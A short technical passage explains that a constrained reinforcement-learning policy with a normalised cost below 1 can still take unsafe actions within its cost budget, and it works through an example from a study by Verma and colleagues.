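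A policy can also have a cost below 1 and still break a "never" rule, because that only means the total cost stayed within an allowance. Verma and colleagues set this allowance at 30, 40 or 50 in one of their tests. If each unsafe step costs one unit and the allowance is 40, a score of 0.36 corresponds to about 14 unsafe steps per run.
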